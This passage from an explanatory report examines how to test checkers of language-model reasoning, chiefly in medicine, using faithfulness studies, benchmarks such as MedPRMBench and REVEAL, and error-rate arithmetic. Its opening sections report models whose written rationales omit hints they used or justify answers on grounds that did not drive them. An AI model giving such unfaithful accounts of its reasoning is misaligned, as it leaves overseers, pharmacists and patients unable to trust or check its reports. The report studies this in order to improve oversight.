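Which text the checker receives also matters. In a rougher keyword test, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking passages but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression, though a short final answer may omit the hint because it omits most of the reasoning. Either way, a checker given only the final answer would usually miss the hint.

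These percentages depend heavily on the method. A second way of judging the same cases gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in Young's test, but 39% of the time in an earlier study by Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), which used less explicit hints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25% of the time in that study.

#### Experiments without hints

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) used 4,834 pairs of reversed questions. In one pair, the questions were whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" to the first question 198 times out of 200, and "no" to the second 126 times out of 200. In one pair of responses, it compared hemispheres for the first question,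 but for the second it argued that such a comparison means little across continents. Checking both locations against a graph would confirm them but wouldn't expose the change of argument.

Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if a model did much better on one than the other and its errors matched a general bias toward "yes" or "no". The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. The low rates for reasoning models are encouraging, but the test detects only inconsistent answers. A model can answer both questions correctly and still give reasons that it didn't use. Some inconsistency may also arise because different wording leads a model to recall different facts.

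The most detailed evidence for medicine comes from *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers changed details in medical exam questions, such as a patient's age or the severity of a condition. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and Llama 3.1 8B correctly chose acetazolamide. When they changed "acute" to "chronic", the model still wrote about the acute illness and gave the same answer. Every step in that rationale could match a knowledge graph, even though the rationale was about the wrong condition.

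In the 11 models whose rationales Xu and colleagues could examine, 72.9% of the edits that introduced a new detail affected neither the rationale nor the answer. Two clinicians judged that the original answer remained defensible after nearly all the edits, so the unchanged answers aren't a fault in themselves. It is more worrying that the rationales so rarely mentioned the new detail. In a separate test of 14 models, damaging the rationale and having the model continue from it hardly changed accuracy. Most of these models were small or old, so the figures may be too pessimistic for today's best models.

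Other medical studies suggest the same. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes an experiment by Afolabi and colleagues in which removing one step of a rationale at a time changed the model's prediction for only about 10% of steps. This may understate the steps' importance, because removing one of two steps that contain the same information will have no effect. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested 150 medical exam questions and found that correct answers often had less faithful explanations than incorrect ones. One plausible reason is that a model relies less on the steps when it can produce the answer without them.

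#### When the written steps do matter

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, predicted from a model's internal activity whether it would use an outside tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Altering that activity reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test, and the model's written reasoning often justified the new decision. But *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports little success in changing answers this way in the one reasoning model it tested.

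Arithmetic gives a different result. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped two small models partway through school math problems. The models already had the answer after the first step in fewer than 5% of the problems they eventually got right. Written steps therefore seem to matter more when a model has to calculate than when it can recall the answer, and many medical exam questions probably depend more on recall.

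### When it matters where an argument came from

If the steps are true and sufficient to establish the conclusion, a pharmacist can act on them regardless of how the model reached its answer. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author found it, and an appeal court can review a judge's written reasons even if the judge began with a hunch. Xu and colleagues call the rationales they studied "decorative" rather than misleading, and accept that a rationale written after the fact may still help a reader check the answer.

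This is a good reply, but it requires the steps to be sufficient, which is rare in medicine. One omitted fact can overturn a medical argument, though not a valid proof. In the aspirin case, that fact is the child's age. A model that has already selected an answer may include only the facts that favor it. The pharmacist then has to look outside the rationale for facts against that answer.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports that most of the tested models wrote highly similar steps even when they gave opposite answers to the same question on different occasions. If nearly the same steps can accompany both answers, confirming those steps doesn't show which answer is right.

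The reply also fails when someone uses a rationale to predict what the model will do in other cases. Suppose a model recommends a low dose and cites the patient's poor kidney function. A hospital may assume that the model will account for kidney function in the next patient too, which is safe only if kidney function actually influenced the first answer.

#### How well explanations predict behavior

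Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this kind of prediction with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, many of them medical. Five other models saw a model's answer to the first case and predicted its answer to the second, with and without its explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provided:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

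If accuracy rose from 80% to 84%, for example, the gain would be 4 of a possible 20 points, or 20%. The actual gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the explanations contained useful information about how the models behave. However, much of that information could have come from an outside model. For the GPT-5 family, a model's own explanation gave a gain of 35.9%, while an explanation by an outside model that had chosen the same answer gave 31.7%.

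In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue toward four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although anyone who trusted its stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue.

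Running the model on the other cases is more reliable than predicting its responses. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) investigated unexpected model behavior by editing the prompt and collecting new responses. Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed two parameters. Three tools for reading a model's internal activity didn't help other models predict the effects of such edits. An investigation with 5 to 15 experiments cost roughly $1 to $2.

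A hospital could change only the kidney result in a test record and see whether the recommended dose changes. It could also use the graph's contraindications and dose conditions to choose which details to change.

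## Testing the checker before relying on it

A hospital or law firm has to measure how often a checker's verdicts are wrong on rationales from the intended use. It can't work out the error rate from the checker's design, because the rate depends on the model that writes the rationales, the questions people ask and how much of the subject the graph covers. Published studies rarely report error rates. Xiang and colleagues had no clinicians' labels for the steps that VeriLLMed checked, and the students who evaluated Nguyen and colleagues' program judged agreement with a reference path.

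### How to run the test

Suppose a hospital wants to check a model's answers to questions about drug interactions. It could test a checker like this:

1. Decide which error rates would be acceptable, before anyone sees the results.
2. Draw a random sample of real questions and the rationales that the model wrote for them.
3. Have at least two pharmacists label every step independently, without seeing the checker's verdicts.
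4. Run the checker, and count missed errors, false alarms and unjudged steps separately.
5. Trace each failure to its cause.

The sample should include rationales with correct answers. *MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis for the wrong reasons in up to a third of cases. The pharmacists also need to label the steps that the checker passed. If they reviewed only the flagged steps, they would find false alarms but not missed errors.

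Errors are usually rare, so the test needs many labeled steps. If 5% of steps are wrong, 1,000 steps (about 170 six-step rationales) contain only 50 errors. If a checker misses five of them, its measured miss rate is 10%, but its true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 21%. With 20 misses among 200 errors, the range narrows to 7% to 15%, but finding 200 errors takes about 4,000 labeled steps. Steps in the same rationale often go wrong together, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

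To trace a failure, a tester can correct the output of one stage by hand, rerun the later stages and see whether the verdict changes. Suppose the checker flags the true step "Diflucan slows the enzyme that breaks down warfarin." Any of four stages could be responsible:

| Stage | What may have gone wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The program produced one triple where the step needs two | Better instructions or examples for the extractor |
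| Linking | It didn't match "Diflucan" to the node for fluconazole | A list of brand names |
| Graph | The graph has no link from fluconazole to CYP2C9 | Add the fact, with its source |
| Decision rule | The rule doesn't accept "slows" as a match for "inhibits" | A list of equivalent relations |

Some of a checker's apparent failures are mistakes in the test. *DATUM* (2026) describes a checker for reasoning about places and distances that located 254 of 283 planted errors. The checker rejected 11 of the other 29 outright without locating the error. Another 12 were changes to distances too small to affect the conclusion, which left six real misses.

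### Why most flags can be false alarms

If 50 of 1,000 steps are wrong, a checker that gives the right verdict on 90% of wrong steps and 90% of sound ones will flag 45 wrong steps and 95 sound ones. Only 45 of its 140 flags, or 32%, mark real errors. Its passes are more reliable, because only five of the 860 steps that pass are wrong, or 0.6%, compared with 5% before the check.

The checker is more likely to raise a false alarm on a whole rationale than on a single step. If it wrongly flags 10% of correct steps and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one step in about 47% of flawless six-step rationales (1 − 0.9⁶).

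The result changes if the checker separates steps that the graph contradicts from those it merely fails to support. Here is one way the same 1,000 steps might divide, with made-up numbers:

| Verdict | Wrong steps | Sound steps |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 5 | 855 |
| Unsupported | 30 | 90 |
| Contradicted | 15 | 5 |

If the checker flags only contradicted steps, it raises 20 flags, and 15 of them (75%) are real errors. About 97% of flawless six-step rationales get no flags. But the checker catches only 15 of the 50 errors, down from 45. Most of the other 35 are among the 120 unsupported steps, a quarter of which are wrong. Reporting the 75% without mentioning that 120 steps went unjudged would make the checker look far better than it is.

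The binary checker's raw pass rate is misleading too. It passes 86% of steps, which suggests that 14% are wrong when only 5% are. With measured error rates, a developer can correct for this:

true share of sound steps = (share passed + share of wrong steps caught − 1) / J

Youden's J is the share of wrong steps caught plus the share of sound steps accepted, minus 1. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that flags steps at random. Here J is 0.8, and the formula gives (0.86 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8, or 95%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both shares from human-labeled cases and giving a margin of error that reflects the limited number of those cases.

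The correction can fail when the rationales come from a different model than the one used to measure the checker's error rates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used Mistral Large to grade two small models' answers to biology questions. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09, barely better than chance, on answers from Gemma 3. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models made the better model appear worse with high confidence. A hospital that replaces its model should therefore test the checker again.

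### REVEAL: models' own mistakes, labeled by people

Two public sets of labeled steps can give a buyer an early indication. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, introduced REVEAL, which has 817 general-knowledge questions, 1,226 answers from three language models and 4,207 steps. The errors are ones that the models made on their own. Annotators labeled each step for:

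- **Relevance:** whether it helps to answer the question.
- **Source support:** whether Wikipedia passages fully support it, partly support it, contradict it or do neither. This applies only to steps that state outside facts.
- **Logic:** whether it follows from the question and the earlier steps. This applies only to steps that draw an inference.

The last two labels correspond to Lee and Hockenmaier's groundedness and validity, so a step can count as valid even if it rests on a false fact. If a checker returned only "wrong", the developer would have to work out whether to fix the model's facts or its reasoning.

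Jacovi and colleagues split the labeling into two tasks, one for source support and one for logic, because reading a passage closely and looking for gaps in an argument can interfere with each other. Agreement among the five annotators per step was still modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for source support and 0.46 for logic, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They moved 18% of the answers to a separate set because fewer than three annotators agreed about some step. The main set therefore has cleaner labels, but it is easier than real use, where the checker also has to deal with disputed steps.

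In the main set, only 204 of 1,002 answers had every step both supported and logical. Unsupported steps appeared in 77.3% of answers and illogical steps in 18.5%. But Jacovi and colleagues looked closely at 20 unsupported steps and found that 12 were true. Sometimes the search had returned the wrong passage, and sometimes the annotator needed one more fact, such as which teams play in Spain's La Liga. The sample is small, but it suggests that a checker that treats unsupported steps as false would often be wrong, whether it checks them against text or a graph.

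The language models tested as checkers are long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. All four models judged whole answers better when a program combined their verdicts on separate steps than when they gave a single verdict, and this result may still be useful. GPT-3's score rose from 35.6 to 71.9 out of 100.

### MedPRMBench: errors planted in medical reasoning

*MedPRMBench* is much larger and entirely medical. Its test set has 6,500 questions, each with a sound rationale and a damaged copy, with 113,910 labeled steps in all. The researchers first marked which steps in a sound rationale were prerequisites for others and which mattered for safety. Language models then created the damaged copy by making a specified kind of change at a chosen step, such as replacing a medical fact, deleting a safety check, inventing a test result or altering a number. A program compared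 the two versions to confirm which steps had changed, and 86 physicians reviewed the results.

Two physicians separately labeled 1,000 cases and agreed on 84.7% of steps (kappa 0.69). If they were equally reliable and erred independently, each would be wrong on about 8% of steps, so a perfect checker would appear to make mistakes when scored against either physician's labels. Their agreement may also be inflated, because both started from the same proposed labels and could accept them unchanged.

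The researchers adopted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and dropped 1,600 cases that failed this vote. This removed some careless corrections, but it may also have removed errors that physicians notice and language models miss, which are the most important ones to include in a test.

The main score averages two F1 scores, one for wrong steps and one for sound steps. GPT-5.4 scored highest of the 20 language models prompted to act as judges, with 75.4%. A version of Qwen3 8B that the researchers trained on similar damaged rationales scored 86.6%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than those tested. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates:

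| Checker | Wrong steps caught | Sound steps accepted | J | Real errors among flags, if 5% of steps are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, trained on this task | 75.7% | 95.2% | 0.71 | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 74.3% | 0.53 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.5% | 69.1% | 0.52 | 12% |
| Med-PRM | 83.8% | 39.9% | 0.24 | 7% |
| QwQ-32B | 85.7% | 15.9% | 0.02 | 5% |

Of the models in the table, QwQ-32B catches the largest share of errors, but it is useless as a checker because it flags correct steps almost as often as wrong ones. The last column is lower than the benchmark's own results suggest because about a third of the steps in the benchmark's damaged rationales are wrong. At that rate, about 61% of the steps GPT-5.4 flags are wrong.

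The projection may be too pessimistic, since the figures for sound steps come only from rationales that also contain errors. The trained model flagged 4.8% of those sound steps. If false alarms were equally common and independent in the flawless rationales, which average 8.4 steps, about a third of these rationales would have had at least one false alarm. Only 2.0% did. The model's false alarms are concentrated in rationales with real errors, which a reviewer would need to check anyway, so a buyer should measure false alarms on flawless rationales separately.

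Detection also varied greatly by type of error. The trained model caught 97.5% of the steps with altered numbers but only 68.8% of those with missing safety checks and 53.4% of those with missing prerequisites. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) also found that omissions were the hardest errors for both people and models to detect. A hospital that mainly wanted to catch overlooked allergies would not see this weakness in a single average.

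### Why planted errors may be easier to find

A planted error may clash with the text around it. Suppose someone changes the first step of the warfarin rationale to "Fluconazole inhibits CYP2D6." The second step still says that CYP2C9 breaks down warfarin, so even a reader who knows no pharmacology can see that the enzymes don't match. A model that had learned the wrong mechanism would probably have written CYP2D6 in both steps, and the steps would agree.

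Edits can also leave traces in the wording. *MedPRMBench* reports a simple classifier trained on word patterns in isolated steps, without the question or the neighboring steps. It would pick out the wrong step about 75% of the time when given a wrong step and a sound one matched for length and position. Some planted errors are recognizably false on their own, but a program that counts words has little medical knowledge, so it was probably relying mostly on traces of the editing.

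In another test, the researchers replaced each question with one about a different patient and left the rationale unchanged. The trained model kept 96.7% of its verdicts, and 96.6% even on steps that were wrong because they ignored the patient's circumstances. It evidently made little use of the patient's details, so part of its high score may come from recognizing the style of the planted errors, since the same procedure produced the errors in its training data.

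The severity of the test errors also matters. Under the researchers' rules, 97.3% of the damaged rationales had major or critical errors. On a set of 700 subtler cases with unchanged final answers, eight of the nine leading commercial and open models scored lower than on the full set, though the average drop was only 1.5 points.

Gaps in the graph may also make natural errors harder for a graph checker to catch than planted ones. Language models probably make more mistakes about obscure drugs and rare diseases, and the coverage figures for graphs suggest that facts on these subjects are missing most often. If an error is planted in a common fact, the graph is likely to contain a triple that exposes it.

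Natural errors are harder to use in a test because someone has to find them first. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) tested its method on a small model's natural mistakes, but GPT-4.1 supplied the labels. The results therefore show how well the method agreed with GPT-4.1, including on any steps it mislabeled. Planted errors are still useful for a quick first test, since a checker that can't find them can be rejected before it takes up the pharmacists' time. They are particularly useful for testing rare but dangerous mistakes that a random sample might not contain.

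### Graphs compared with judges and text search

There seems to be no large test that compares a graph checker, a language model as judge and a text-searching checker on the same labeled medical steps. None of the checkers in *MedPRMBench*'s published comparison looks up steps in a graph, and REVEAL's evidence is Wikipedia text. The nearest result for graph checking is the small study by Zhou and colleagues, in which clinicians had marked as errors 65% of the claims that FAITH flagged. This figure can't be compared with the 14% projected for GPT-5.4, because the share of flags that are real errors depends on how common errors are in the material being checked.

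Checkers that search medical text have more published results, though most of those results concern answers rather than reasoning steps. In *Med-PRM*, Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) retrieved guidelines, textbook passages and research papers for each question and its rationale. A large language model used these documents and the correct answer to label each step as right or wrong. The team then trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict those labels from the question, the documents and the rationale. A rationale's score is the lowest score among its steps.

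Medical experts labeled 180 steps from six questions, and the large model's labels correlated with theirs at 0.74 on easy questions and 0.71 on hard ones. An older method, which labels a step by whether continuing from it ever leads to the correct answer, reached only 0.31 on the hard questions because it penalized sound early steps. These results are good evidence for Yun and colleagues' labeling method, but weaker evidence for the finished checker, which isn't given the correct answer and was trained on the set that the six questions came from. On *MedPRMBench*, the released version wrongly flagged about 60% of sound steps. It had been trained on mistakes from a small model's own rationales, so the benchmark's planted errors may have been unfamiliar.

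Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, present Med-TIV, a checker that can search more than once. It reads a rationale, then queries research abstracts and textbooks and reads the passages it finds until it can decide. It gives one verdict for the whole rationale, with a written justification. Med-TIV was trained only on labels for whole rationales, so nobody had to label individual steps.

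To compare the checkers, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 7B write up to 32 rationales for each MedQA question, then used each checker to help choose the answer. MedS³ is an earlier medical checker that doesn't search text.

| How the answer was chosen | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A single attempt | 60.96% |
| Plain majority vote | 66.38% |
| With MedS³ | 64.89% |
| With Med-PRM | 69.99% |
| With Med-TIV | 75.26% |

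Med-TIV did best by a clear margin, and using MedS³ was worse than counting votes. But search contributed only a small part of Med-TIV's gain. In a separate comparison, training the checker without search raised accuracy from 60.96% to 69.60%, and adding search raised it to 70.54%. Zhang and colleagues also note that the text collection may lack recent findings, rare diseases and regional guidelines, which are the same kinds of gaps found in knowledge graphs.

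Finding wrong steps and choosing better answers are different skills. The model trained on *MedPRMBench* was by far the best in that study at scoring steps, but using its scores to weight a vote among answers improved accuracy by only 0.24 to 1.10 points over a plain vote. A hospital that wants to show pharmacists which step is wrong therefore can't rely on answer accuracy to choose a checker.

#### When a graph adds something

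A graph is most useful for checking plausible claims that have a definite answer on record. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) had three language models judge how verifiable 108 medical answers were. Without outside information, the judges gave nearly the same average score to answers backed by a graph (4.59 out of 5), answers that used retrieved guidelines (4.58) and plain model answers (4.34). The researchers then gave the judges a report on which cited papers existed and what they were about, and concluded that a judge without such data measures only how plausible a citation looks. A program can find an invented citation to a medical paper or a statute with a simple lookup.

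A graph could also help check medical facts. The trained model caught only 67.2% of the *MedPRMBench* steps that conflicted with medical evidence. Some of these steps involve guidelines or patient details that plain triples can't express, but a lookup could catch a wrong enzyme or drug class. A graph helps much less with a faulty inference or a missing condition.

The best way to find out whether a knowledge graph catches errors that a language model misses is to run both checkers on the same labeled steps. Suppose the model catches 40 of 50 errors and the graph contradicts 15. Those 15 could include all ten errors that the model missed, or none of them. If they include only two, and the graph also raises five new false alarms, a hospital may decide that the graph isn't worth maintaining.

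### What to report, and what a person should decide

A report on a checker should let a reader repeat the arithmetic for their own error rate. It should state:

- which model wrote the rationales, where the questions came from, and the version and date of the graph
- the exact rule for calling a step confirmed, contradicted or unsupported
- how many rationales, steps and wrong steps the test contained, and whether the errors were natural or planted
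- who labeled the steps, how often they agreed, and what happened to disputed steps
- the missed-error and false-alarm rates, with margins of error, for each important type of mistake
- the share of steps left unjudged, and how many of those were wrong
- the share of flawless rationales that passed without a flag
- how many failures came from extraction, linking, the graph and the decision rule
- how a language model did as judge on the same steps

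The report should also distinguish kinds of uncertainty. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) uses "no evidence" when a search finds nothing relevant and "ambiguous" when sources conflict. Conflicts are common in medicine, where two guidelines may disagree, and searching for more text may not settle them. *MedFact* (2025) also has a label for claims that the evidence only partly supports, which could cover a correct drug with an unconfirmed dose.

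A person should review every contradicted step that could affect the decision, along with the triple that contradicts it. In the worked example, one in four contradiction flags is false, so the system shouldn't rewrite the answer automatically. A person should also review conflicts between sources and any pass that depends on an approximate match between a phrase and a node.

Unsupported steps need sorting, because sending them all to a pharmacist would mean reviewing nearly half of the flawless rationales. The hospital could require review when a step concerns a dose, an allergy, a contraindication or a drug too new to be in the graph, and mark the others as unverified. In law, if the case record doesn't mention an exception, a lawyer should decide whether it applies. REVEAL and *MedPRMBench* don't cover law, so a firm would have to label its own cases to learn how often its checker is wrong.

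Steps the checker confirms also need occasional review, because the errors it missed are among them. A pharmacist could label a random sample each month and look for changes after an update to the model or the graph. For high-risk decisions, the pharmacist should also read the patient's record for anything the rationale left out.
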